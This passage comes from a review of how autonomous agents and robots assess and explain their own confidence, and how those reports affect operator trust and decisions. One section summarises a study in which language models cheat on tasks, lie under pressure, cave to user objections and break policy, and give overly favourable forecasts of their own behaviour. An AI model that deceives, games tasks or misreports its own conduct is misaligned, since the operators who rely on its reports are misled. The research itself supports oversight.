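| What the agent observes now | The gauge shows 5 units, but the battery may hold 4 | Only if the rollouts start from both charges |
| Chance in the world | A headwind on any leg | Yes |
| Errors in the transition model | The chance of a headwind isn't really 10% | No, unless the agent runs several models |
| Other people and agents | Another drone is using the charger | Only behaviour that the model contains |

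Suppose there is a 10% chance that the battery holds only 4 units. A single headwind would then bring the drone down, so the chance of loss would be 34.4%. The overall chance of loss would be 0.9(5.2%) + 0.1(34.4%) = 8.1%, which is above the 6% at which charging becomes worthwhile. Rollouts that all start from 5 units would still give about 5%, no matter how many the drone ran. The National Academies list other sources of uncertainty at this stage, such as missing or outdated data and conflicting sensor readings.

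Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, separate chance in the world (aleatoric uncertainty) from errors in the model (epistemic uncertainty). They train several neural networks on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of model error. The drone could do something similar with two weather models that fit its past flights equally well. One model puts the chance of a headwind at 5% per leg and the other at 15%. They predict a 1.4% and an 11% chance of loss, which average 6.2%. The average chance of a headwind is still 10%, but the risk is higher than before because a loss requires two headwinds, and doubling the chance of a headwind nearly quadruples the chance of two.

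This method can't reveal an error that all the models share. For example, both weather models treat each leg as independent. If a headwind on one leg really meant a headwind on all four, a 10% chance of a headwind would give a 10% chance of loss.

Chance and model error are also hard to separate during training, because if a network learns to estimate chance from its own errors, the estimate will include some model error. Acharya and colleagues therefore trained another network on the differences between real trajectories and the predictions of individual models. They tested this method on a simulated drone carrying a payload of unknown weight, which had to reach a target in time from 250 different starting conditions. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A lower score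 is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

| Method | Ample training data | Limited training data |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network for chance | 0.190 | 0.245 |
| Similar network without the separation | 0.272 | 0.327 |
| Network that assumes bell-shaped errors at each step | 0.712 | 0.782 |

The new method was the most accurate, but with limited data it was barely more accurate than always predicting 50%. The scores in the last row are possible only if the network usually gave the wrong outcome a high probability.

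Other people and agents can change their behaviour in ways that a system's simulations don't include. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a delivery vehicle that a pursuer tries to catch on a road network. If fuel becomes expensive, the pursuer may stop chasing and wait in ambush. The vehicle would still simulate the old chase, so its confidence would not change.

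### Comparing the results with a standard

Even with a good model, an operator may want to know whether the likely results are good enough. Israelsen and colleagues propose that an agent assess itself on five factors: whether it has understood the user's intentions, whether its model fits the world, whether its planning method is adequate, whether the expected outcomes are acceptable, and how it has done before. The paper gives working methods for two of these, planning and outcomes. The outcome assessment has four steps:

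1. The operator sets a threshold z*, the worst result that would still be acceptable.
2. The agent simulates the task many times and records the result z of each run.
3. It calculates the average surplus U, counting runs below the threshold as zero, and the average shortfall L, counting runs above it as zero.
4. It combines them into a score between −1 and 1:

I_O = (U − L) / (U + L)

A score of 1 means that every run beat the threshold, −1 means that every run fell short, and 0 means that gains and losses balance. (The general formula raises U and L to a power k, which makes the score more or less sensitive near zero.)

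On the direct route, the delivery drone ends with 10 − 4 = 6 points if it delivers and −40 − 4 = −44 if it goes down. With a threshold of 0, U is 0.9477(6) = 5.69 and L is 0.0523(44) = 2.30, which gives a score of 0.42. On the detour, the drone always ends with 3 points.

| Operator's threshold | Direct route | Detour to charger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.42 | 1 |
| 4 points | −0.14 | −1 |

With the lower threshold, the drone would report more confidence in the detour than in the route it chose. The drone is working correctly, because it picks the route with the higher average result, while the confidence score depends on how results fall around the threshold. But an operator who saw both scores would reasonably ask why the drone was taking the less certain route. With the higher threshold, which the detour can never meet, the drone would report more confidence in its chosen route.

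The score also combines how likely a bad result is with how bad it would be. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of two equally likely results, −5 and 25. With a threshold of 0, the score is 0.67, even though half the runs fall below the threshold. They also note that a moderately positive score can come from frequent small gains with a rare large loss, or from frequent small losses with a rare large gain. The delivery drone's 0.42 is an example of the first. A simpler version uses only the share of runs that meet the threshold. It would give the drone 0.90, which reflects the low chance of a loss but not its size.

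A low score can result from a difficult task or from poor planning. In one simulation, the delivery vehicle followed the best possible policy and still scored below zero because the roads made escape difficult. In another, every run went badly because the planner had stopped before it found a good policy. More planning time would help only in the second case, so Israelsen and colleagues recommend reporting the quality of the planning alongside the expected outcome.

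The number of runs also matters. If a small batch contains no losses, the delivery drone would report a score of 1, or complete confidence.

### Whether the reports improve decisions

Israelsen and colleagues summarize an experiment in which 255 people supervised the delivery vehicle. For each randomly generated map, they decided whether to approve the delivery or cancel it. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the pursuer caught the vehicle, and lost a little for cancelling. People who received reports on both the expected outcome and the planning did significantly better than the other groups. Their trust in the vehicle was only slightly higher, which is consistent with how often it failed at this difficult task.

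In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 participants guided a simulated robot across a grid. Craters ended the task, and debris made the robot swerve when it drove itself. Participants could let the robot drive, steer it by hand or abort the task. Before some tasks, the robot ran 100 simulations and reported its confidence in words, such as "good". For some participants, it picked the words at random instead.

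Teams failed significantly less often with accurate reports than with no reports, a moderate effect. Participants also aborted more often when they received reports, so some of the avoided failures were probably aborted missions. The statistical test left out the random reports, so it can't rule out that any report, accurate or not, would have made people more careful.

Accurate reports did not significantly increase trust, but the robot's driving performance had a large effect on it. A related paper, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), did find increased trust, along with better-informed choices about when to let the robot drive. Those choices matter more to an operator than the added trust. A report that a mission will probably fail is useful because it makes the operator rely on the robot less.

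### Reports that go out of date

A confidence report made before departure is based on conditions at that time. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) tests a simulated robot that reassesses its confidence when its observations become too unlikely under its earlier predictions. The robot chose which of three places to deliver to, based on its confidence in reaching each. In half the tests, the researchers moved the obstacles after ten steps without updating the robot's map.

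When the obstacles did not move, a single assessment at the start worked as well as repeated ones, and both led to more deliveries than a random choice. When the obstacles moved, the robot that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than the one that assessed only at the start. In a further test, its confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared. An operator needs to know about both kinds of change, since a robot that has become more capable may no longer need close supervision.

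Reassessment can take too long to be useful. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), the robot checked its observations in about 0.003 seconds, but each full assessment took about 46 seconds because it ran ten simulations in a detailed virtual environment. The robot's target was to reach its goal within 60 seconds of driving. A more sensitive trigger for reassessment kept the reported confidence closer to the truth but used more computing time. The paper also shows a person using the reports to decide when to take control, though only as a demonstration.

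### Explanations built from a robot's beliefs

A score shows the operator how confident the agent is but not what that confidence is based on. An agent can provide both if it plans with a partially observable model. In such a model, Saulières explains, the agent's observations give only partial information about the state. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities, together called its belief, after every observation.

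Suppose a robot searches buildings for weapons, and 20% of the buildings contain one. Its sensors detect 90% of weapons and give a false alarm in 10% of safe buildings. If they detect nothing, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a weapon is there anyway:

Pr(weapon | no detection) = 0.1(0.2) / [0.1(0.2) + 0.9(0.8)] ≈ 0.027

A robot might tell its operator that it is about 97% confident that a building is safe. In 2016, Ning Wang, David Pynadath and Susan Hill used sentence templates to turn a robot's beliefs and predicted outcomes into explanations like this. A template for a delivery drone might produce: "The gauge shows 5 units, but there is a 10% chance that the battery holds 4. The chance of loss on the direct route is 8%."

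*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes an experiment with such robots. Each participant worked with one robot on three missions. The robot always gave its conclusion, for example that a building was safe. Depending on the group, it added nothing, its level of confidence, or the readings from two or three of its sensors, such as "My sensors have not detected any NBC [nuclear, biological or chemical] weapons in here." One version was always right, while the other had a faulty camera and missed threats that could only be found by sight.

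The type of explanation significantly affected trust, how often people followed the robot, and how often they decided correctly. With the faulty robot, better explanations correlated with better decisions. Explanations could help less with the other robot, since following it was always correct. The correlation doesn't show whether confidence levels or sensor readings helped more, but readings could help people notice a faulty sensor. If a broken camera cut the detection rate to 50% and the robot's model still assumed 90%, the robot would report a 3% chance of danger when the real chance was 12%. Seeing that the camera never found anything could make a person suspicious, but "97% confident" alone would give no sign of the fault.

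### Words, numbers and intervals

Words are quick to read, but their meaning depends on the thresholds the designer sets. In their 2022 experiment, Conlon and colleagues used five labels from "very bad" to "very good", and the 2024 paper uses the same five with different boundaries. A score four-fifths of the way up the scale is "good" in the first and "very good" in the second. Broad labels also hide important differences. MIRIAM, the chat system for underwater vehicles, labels anything above 80% as "high" confidence, so it would report "high" confidence that the drone will survive whether the risk of losing it was 5% or 0.1%.

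A label can also suggest the wrong probability. The instructions in the 2022 experiment defined "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations. That was roughly right in the experiment, where the robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for driving into a crater. But the delivery drone's −0.14, for a threshold of 4 points, would also count as "fair", even though the drone would meet that threshold on 95% of flights.

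Sometimes an operator needs a number to make a decision. Participants in the 2022 experiment started each task with 5 points, lost all of them if the robot failed and kept 2 if they aborted. For someone who left all the driving to the robot, aborting was therefore worthwhile only if the chance of failure was above 60%. A person can't tell from the word "bad" whether it is. The experiment used only words, so it doesn't show whether people would have used percentages well.

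An agent that reports a single number can still leave out disagreement between its models. With its two weather models, the drone could report a 6% chance of loss or "1% or 11%, depending on the forecast". The second version gives the operator a reason to wait for a better forecast. A 95% interval from 1,000 rollouts of one model (about 4% to 7%) would not give the operator that reason, because it doesn't account for errors in the model.

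Showing confidence also has drawbacks. The National Academies cite a 1990 experiment by Selcon in which people took longer to decide when a system's confidence in its recommendations was high. They also cite work by Endsley and Kiris (1994) in which decision time depended on how the display presented confidence. Findings are mixed on whether uncertainty information adds to workload. The best format is still unknown, but for now it seems safest to show a short label with the probability next to it, and to give the main source of doubt on request.

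### Methods with guarantees

Whatever the format, predictions made with 90% confidence should come true about 90% of the time. Designers can use an agent's track record to correct its confidence. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich train a second model to check a robot's own assessment. In tests with a simulated navigation task and a real robot arm, the second model corrected the probabilities as well as standard methods did. It was also much better than some of the original assessments at distinguishing future successes from failures. Probabilities can be right on average without making that distinction. Suppose the drone's chance of loss is 1% on calm days and 43% on stormy ones, and one day in ten is stormy. A drone that reported a 5% chance every morning would be about right on average over the year, but its operator would get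 no warning of the higher risk on stormy days.

Conformal prediction goes further and gives a mathematical guarantee, using a set of past cases that the agent did not train on. Most versions produce an interval, such as a range of arrival times that will contain the real one at least 90% of the time. An operator with a deadline usually has the opposite problem, and wants the probability of arriving before a particular time. Guyer and Dietterich (2022), in *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, provide a method for this. Applied to the drone, it would work as follows:

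1. For each of 99 past flights, the drone looks up the probability it had given to arriving no later than it actually did.
2. If its predictions were accurate, this probability would be below 0.8 on about 80% of the flights. Suppose it was below 0.8 on only 69.
3. On a new flight, the drone's model gives an 80% chance of arriving by the deadline. The method corrects this to about 70%.

More past flights make the correction finer. With 99, the lower and upper bounds for the chance of landing in a chosen interval are two percentage points apart. The agent can repeat the calculation at every step and alert the operator when the probability falls below an agreed level. Guyer and Dietterich call this an "autonomy contract". In one of their examples, the manager of a programme to control an invasive species could ask for more money while there was still time to spend it. The probabilities were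 well calibrated in that task and in StarCraft II.

The guarantee requires the past and new cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same conditions and their order doesn't matter. If a drone's predictions were calibrated in summer, the guarantee would not cover them in winter or after an update to the drone's policy. The guarantee also holds on average over all cases, not for each one, so it doesn't rule out a drone that gives the same 5% estimate every morning.

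*CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a robot that searches unfamiliar buildings for an object. A vision-language model scores the robot's possible actions at each step. The method uses the scores of correct actions in past searches to set a cutoff that would keep every correct action in, say, 90% of searches. The robot tries the actions that pass the cutoff, starting with the highest score, and turns back when one leads nowhere. The paper proves that this gives the robot at least a 90% probability of reaching the object.

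Besides exchangeability, the proof requires that a route to the object exist among the actions the robot considers, that the robot carry out its actions reliably, and that it have enough steps to go back and try every remaining option. A robot in an office building may come close to meeting these conditions, but the delivery drone can't, because it uses charge on each wrong turn and doesn't regain it by turning back.

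## Testing whether the explanation matches the agent and the world

An explanation of a prediction can be wrong in two ways. The agent's model may not match the world, so that even an accurate account of its reasoning gives the operator a false prediction. Or the explanation may not match the agent, as when a drone cites the wind but is charging because its parcel is heavy. These errors need separate tests, because an explanation can pass one and fail the other. Finding a wrong model requires comparing the agent's predictions with facts about the world, while finding a misreported reason requires comparing the explanation with what the agent computes or does.

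### An accurate account of a wrong model

Suppose the true chance of a headwind is 0.3 per leg, but the delivery drone's model still uses 0.1. With 0.3 in the earlier formula for at most one headwind, the true chance of success on the direct route is:

0.7⁴ + 4(0.3)(0.7³) = 0.2401 + 0.4116 ≈ 0.652

The true value of the route is 0.6517(10) + 0.3483(−40) − 4, or about −11.4.

| | Drone's model (headwind 0.1) | Reality (headwind 0.3) |
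|---|---|---|
| Chance of delivery, direct route | 0.948 | 0.652 |
| Value of the direct route | 3.385 | −11.4 |
| Value of the detour to the charger | 3 | 3 |

The drone would still fly direct. If the operator asked why, it would answer that charging first would remove a 5% risk of losing the drone but take 3 more steps. The answer is faithful, meaning it matches how the drone chose, because the drone did compare those numbers. But the real risk is 35%, so the operator would be approving a flight that ends in a loss about one time in three. Asking for more detail wouldn't help, because every answer would depend on the same wrong estimate.

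Losses would eventually reveal the error. The chance of two or more losses in five flights is about 2.5% under the drone's model, but 57% with the true wind. The operator could get similar evidence from weather records without risking a drone. The chance of six or more headwinds in 20 legs is about 1% under the drone's model, but 58% in reality. An explanation is therefore easier to test if it includes the predictions behind the outcome, such as the chance of a headwind, as well as the outcome.

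### Inspecting a look-ahead tree

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) looked for wrong predictions in an agent that makes thousands of predictions for each decision. The agent plays Tug of War, the StarCraft II game that Lin and colleagues also used. Every 30 seconds, each player buys buildings in one of two lanes. The buildings produce troops that march and fight on their own. A player can win by destroying either of the opponent's two bases.

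The agent chooses its purchases by building a tree of possible futures with three learned components. The first ranks the available actions so that the agent can ignore most of them. The second, a transition model, predicts the state 30 seconds later, given both players' actions. The third, an evaluation function, estimates the chance of winning from each state at the end of a branch. The agent looks two rounds ahead, assumes that the opponent will always make the most damaging reply, and picks the action with the best result. Because the agent uses this tree to decide, the tree accurately shows how it reached its decision, but any predicted state in it may be wrong.

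Three of the system's developers and two designers of the agent spent about four hours examining trees from 13 games that the agent had lost. Early decisions told them little, because most actions had similar estimated chances of winning. They had more success just before the estimate dropped suddenly, or where it varied sharply from one action to the next. They found several kinds of flaw:

- A base regained health, which the rules don't allow.
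- The opponent had two units of a type that none of its buildings could produce.
- The number of troops in one lane depended on purchases in the other.
- A base had almost no health left, which should have ended the game, but the tree continued for another round and gave the agent a chance of winning.
- Two nearly identical series of purchases led to victory in different lanes.

The team then wrote a script to look for rising health in the trees from six lost games. In four of the games, the agent had predicted an increase at the decision just before the loss, sometimes of more than 10%. Lam and colleagues suspect that the agent needed more training with badly damaged bases, which it rarely encountered late in training because it usually won. If so, its model was least reliable when the agent was losing, which is when an operator would most want to check it.

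The five people knew the agent unusually well, and nobody knows how many flaws they missed. The case study also doesn't show that the flaws they found caused the losses.

### Rules that check every prediction

A year later, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues developed the script into a general tool in *Beyond Value*. The user writes a rule that describes a flaw, and the program searches every tree for matches. A rule can concern a single state (troops without a building to produce them), a change between states (rising health) or a symmetry (swapping the two lanes in the input should only swap them in the prediction).

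The developers tried the tool on one lost game, in which the agent had made 103,520 predictions of a next state. About a quarter of these (26,540) wrongly had the health of the enemy's top base rising by more than 5 points out of 2,000. The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against a range of opponents, so its high win rate had hidden a very common error. However, 5 points is a small change, and the count doesn't measure how many of these errors affected a decision.

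Seven graduate students with some training in reinforcement learning, but no experience with the game, also used the tool. In two-hour sessions that began with a tutorial, they wrote 126 rules. Of these, 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 were usually true, and 16 were mistaken. Most of the valid rules were original rather than adapted from the examples provided.

For the delivery drone, one rule could be that charge never rises during a leg, and another that starting with more charge never makes a loss more likely. The drone with the wrong wind model would pass both. Rules like these find impossible predictions, but a 0.1 chance of a headwind is perfectly possible. To find that kind of error, someone has to compare predictions with what happened. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, in *Why did my AI agent lose?*, describe a display that does this for Tug of War. In their example,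 the agent predicts that its opponent will buy a single unit of the type called immortals, and the opponent buys nine marines. Both purchases are legal, so only the comparison reveals the mistake. (The example is a scenario that demonstrates the display, based on flaws in a trained agent, and not a test with users.)

The rules also require states that people can read, so they wouldn't work for an agent such as MuZero, which in its standard form searches through internal states with no agreed meaning.

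### After-Action Review for AI

People who didn't build the agent may need help deciding what to look for. The US Army has used a structured discussion called an after-action review since the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it for a person assessing an agent:

1. A facilitator explains the task and how the assessment will work.
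2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The assessor writes down what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches the agent and describes what happened.
5. The assessor suggests why it happened, and then sees the agent's explanation.
6. The assessor suggests what the agent should do differently.
7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for several decisions, the assessor sums up what went well and badly.

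Step 3 is meant to stop people from passively accepting whatever the agent does, although nobody has tested its effect separately.

In a first study, 11 students reviewed a game of Tug of War with printed look-ahead trees. Many found that the procedure helped them organise their thoughts. But several became sure that the agent had a long-term plan, such as destroying a particular base, even though the tree was accurate and the agent looked only two rounds ahead. Labelling each projection with how far ahead the agent looks might prevent some of these misreadings.

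A second study compared explanations with and without predicted states. Its 22 participants reviewed the same seven decisions by the same agent. Half saw only the possible actions and an estimated value for each, while the other half could also see the states the agent predicted would follow. The table includes figures from a summary of the research by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*.

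| | Values only | Values and predicted states |
|---|---|---|
| People who made any statement based on the explanation | 5 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Statements based on the explanation | 20 | 48 |
| Statements that reported a flaw or confusion | 4 | 9 |

The people who saw only values made four reports, all objecting to the agent's strategy, such as its failure to spend its money. People who saw predicted states could also identify a particular wrong prediction, such as the number of marines the enemy would have. The groups were too small for a statistical comparison, and the counts don't show whether the reports were correct. Nearly half of the participants only zoomed and moved around the tree, so its initial display mattered a lot.

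In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the review procedure with 65 participants who had experience of strategy games but no training in AI. Everyone saw the same trees for two decisions, and the trees contained 10 known flaws in total. The researchers based these flaws on errors the agent had made, exaggerating those that were hard to notice. Thirty-three participants followed the procedure, and the other 32 looked for problems in their own way.

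| | With the procedure | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the 10 flaws found (with partial credit) | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a known flaw | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Part of the benefit may have come from thoroughness rather than the particular questions, because people using the procedure had to finish each row of the tree before moving to the next.

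Even with the procedure, people missed most of the flaws. This was even though they knew that the agent would lose, could spend up to 40 minutes on each decision, and were examining decisions that the researchers had chosen and that contained flaws. Tabatabai and colleagues point out that in practice people also have to work out which decisions to examine. An operator could use such a review before a drone enters service or after a mission, but not while deciding whether to approve a flight. Engineers would also have to check every report, and only a low share were correct, although some of the others may have described real flaws that weren't among the 10.

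### Predicting an agent from its internal state or by simulation

The Tug of War agent's tree is its actual reasoning, but many agents have nothing so readable. Any explanation of their behaviour is an interpretation that could be wrong. One way to test whether information about an agent reflects what drives its behaviour is to measure how well that information predicts the agent's actions. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares two sources of such information. The first is the agent's internal state, meaning its plans or its activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output). The second is a simulation of the agent in a learned world model.

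Researchers trained four types of agent to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so a mistake may be permanent. A separate neural network then predicted each agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right.

| Agent | How it chooses actions | Best source tested for predicting them |
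|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches possible futures with a learned model | Its own plan |
| Thinker | Learns how to use a model for planning | Its own plans |
| DRC | Has no explicit model but behaves as if it plans | Simulation, if the world model is accurate |
| IMPALA | Has no model and doesn't appear to plan | Simulation, if the world model is accurate |

For MuZero, the predictor was right 40% of the time when given only the current state and action, and 87% of the time when also given the future that MuZero had explored most. That future is MuZero's current plan, but MuZero searches again after every move and may then choose something else, so an operator who sees the plan should expect changes.

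Activations only moderately improved the predictions for DRC and IMPALA. They did not improve predictions of whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen square within five steps. The square had no effect on the reward, so the agents may have ignored it, much as the delivery drone's model leaves out the school.

Simulation worked very well for DRC and IMPALA, and gave better predictions than the plans of the other two agents, MuZero and Thinker. Chung and colleagues didn't simulate those two, which would have had to plan again at every simulated step. But the world model was almost perfect. The researchers then made it worse in three ways: using a smaller network, making a quarter of the agent's actions fail at random, and displaying the agent's position inaccurately. Action predictions based on plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. In a poor model, a simulated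 agent can reach states that it never encountered in training, where it may behave differently from the real agent. For predictions about the chosen square, neither plans nor simulation was consistently better.

These results come from one game and a horizon of five steps, but they suggest simulating an agent when a good model of its surroundings exists, and using the agent's plan when it has one and the model is doubtful. Neither approach corrects a wrong model of the world. A simulation of the delivery drone that assumed too low a chance of a headwind would correctly predict that the drone will fly direct, but would underestimate the risk of losing it.

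### Reading plans from activations

A successful prediction doesn't prove that an agent uses the information behind it. To test whether it does, researchers change that information inside the network and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a DRC agent in Sokoban. They began with linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of activations. For every square on the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes that used the agent's activations did far better than similar probes that used only the board, so their accuracy didn't come only from calculating the moves from the board.

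The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the arrows first followed an obvious but blocked route, then changed to a longer one. Bush and colleagues could also steer the agent into carrying out a different plan by altering the activations to represent it. This is much stronger evidence than prediction alone that the plan helps cause the behaviour.

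A map of arrows like this could be a useful display for an operator, but it can be incomplete. Some of the decoded plans lacked a necessary arrow. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also points out that the box directions don't show the order in which the agent will move the boxes or its route between them. Separate probes can recover much of this information, but researchers have to know what to look for.

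Later steps in a plan are also harder to detect. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes probes of the strong chess program Leela Chess Zero that could detect moves up to the seventh in a sequence. Accuracy fell for later moves and was low for the seventh, though still better than for a random network.

A plan can influence a network without determining what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied the part of Leela that proposes moves. The researchers applied its final stage to the activations at each earlier layer to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 chess puzzles, an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different move.

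The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. Its activations contained the later moves of the winning sequence, and interfering with them made the network less likely to choose the correct first move. But 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one that neither captured a piece nor gave check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers biased the network towards safe play. When they adjusted the activations to counteract this bias, the network chose the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

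An explanation based on the look-ahead would therefore describe a winning attack while the network played something else. These results are for the network alone. In normal play, Leela combines it with a search, which can overrule its first choice. A simple precaution for any agent is to check that the first step of the decoded plan matches the action the agent takes. If it doesn't, the explanation needs to include whatever overrode the plan.

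### Language models as witnesses to their own behaviour

When an operator asks an agent built on a language model what it will do, the answer may not be based on anything specific to that model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with nine sets of tasks, on behaviors such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects, cheating on a task, lying under pressure and breaking a company's policy while using software tools. The tests covered six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models, with each frontier model run both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 12 configurations.

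For each type of behaviour, the researchers measured how often a model did it in different situations and compared those rates with predictions. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
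| Model's answer about itself, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

When given the exact test questions, the models did about as well when asked about AI agents in general as when asked about themselves. Their answers seem to come from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Another language model that read a model's own record made better predictions than the model itself did with the same record (0.28 compared with 0.19).

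The answers were also too favourable. Working from a description, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than the rates they predicted for AI agents in general. An agent's assurance to an operator that it would never ignore an instruction is therefore weak evidence of what it would do.

Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not significantly better at predicting themselves than smaller models. That comparison used only four of the nine sets of tasks, and the results don't rule out a small advantage for frontier models.

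Researchers disagree about whether language models have any special access to their own behaviour. Binder and colleagues, whose work Blandfort and Pawar discuss, trained models to predict features of their own responses and interpreted the results as evidence of such access. In a similar experiment, Blandfort and Pawar found that training could improve a model's predictions of the behaviour it covered. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the model's answers partly described how it had behaved before training. The two findings may be compatible, because predicting a single response differs from predicting how often something will happen across many situations.

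Blandfort and Pawar compared rates of behaviour, not step-by-step plans. A software agent that says it will run the tests and then edit a file may well do so, even if it can't estimate how often it would cheat. In the tasks with many steps, the models saw only the opening situation, so some of their errors may come from the difficulty of predicting a long interaction.

An operator can test announced plans by recording each one, with the reason given, before the agent acts. If a drone reports that it is charging because of the wind, the operator can compare its announced route with the one it flew, then check whether it also charges on calm days.

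## Effects on trust, reliance and team performance

An accurate explanation is only useful if it helps the operator make better decisions. Researchers have tested this mostly with displays based on the SAT model, in which level 1 covers the agent's current state and plans, level 2 its reasoning and level 3 its projection. They typically show participants different amounts of this information and compare the effects on decisions, trust and workload. The results are more encouraging for decisions than for trust, and few experiments tested a projection separately from other information.

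### How researchers measure the effects

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) used several in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, including one in which participants estimate what percentage of the time a robot will act as it should. Reliance is behaviour, such as how often a person follows the agent's advice or how long they leave it in control. Many researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which combines ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Others measure pupil size or performance on a second task. Team performance is how well the person and the agent do the job together.

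None of these measures can replace the others. The table compares three invented operators whose agent gives advice 100 times and is right 80 times.

| Operator | Good advice accepted (of 80) | Bad advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Accepts three-quarters at random | 60 | 15 | 75 | 65 |
| Checks the advice well | 70 | 5 | 75 | 85 |

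The operator who checks the agent's advice and the one who accepts it at random rely on the agent equally often, but the one who checks makes 20 more correct decisions. A display that led both to accept all the advice would help the random operator and harm the careful one. An experiment that reports only an increase in reliance therefore can't show whether the display improved decisions.

Trust and reliance can also move in opposite directions. In Luebbers and colleagues' treasure hunt study, people who saw predicted results followed the system's advice more often but trusted the system less than people who saw the evidence behind the advice. A busy operator may follow advice they doubt because they have no time to check it. Workload and performance don't always change together either, since people may keep up their performance by working harder, or take longer over a decision without feeling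 any busier.

### Choosing between two plans

The clearest test of showing projections to operators used IMPACT, an experimental military interface. For each mission, an agent offered 53 students two plans and recommended one. The recommendation was right 5 times in 8. Students chose the right plan more often when the display showed projected outcomes as well as the agent's reasoning (F(2,104) = 10.31, partial η² = 0.17), and their workload did not change significantly.

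The partial η² means that the type of display accounted for about 17% of the variation in correct choices, after the researchers set aside consistent differences between students. The test compared three displays at once (hence the 2 in F(2,104)), so the 17% does not measure the effect of the projected outcomes alone.

A student who always took the recommended plan would have been right 62.5% of the time. To do better than that, students had to reject some of the bad recommendations. But a student who had been choosing at random could have improved just by agreeing with the agent more often. An increase in correct choices therefore doesn't prove that the projections helped students recognise bad advice.

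The total can also hide differences that matter to an operator. Suppose two people each choose correctly in 6 of 8 missions. One accepts all five good recommendations but rejects only one of the three bad ones. The other accepts three of the good ones and rejects all the bad ones. If a bad plan could destroy a vehicle and an unnecessary rejection only causes a delay, the second person is a much safer supervisor.

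*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an earlier experiment in which people also managed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different level of transparency in each block. Mercado and colleagues concluded that transparency improved performance with no additional drawbacks. According to a review by Bhaskara (2017), *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, trust increased only with the most detailed display, which included uncertainty information as well as the agent's reasoning.

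*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which an agent helped people defend a base with a team of vehicles. Displays with more information improved performance and trust calibration without significantly increasing workload, but people took longer to respond. That delay could matter a great deal to an operator with ten seconds to stop a drone, though it would matter little to someone planning a mission in advance. The paper may be another account of the experiment with 53 students, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

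Findings conflict on how showing uncertainty affects trust. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) warns that it could reduce trust and make an interface seem less usable, whereas Mercado's participants trusted the agent more when they saw it. Whether a rise or fall in trust is desirable depends on how reliable the agent is. People should have limited trust in an agent that is wrong three times in eight, so a display that reduces their trust to a suitable level is useful.

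### The Autonomous Squad Member

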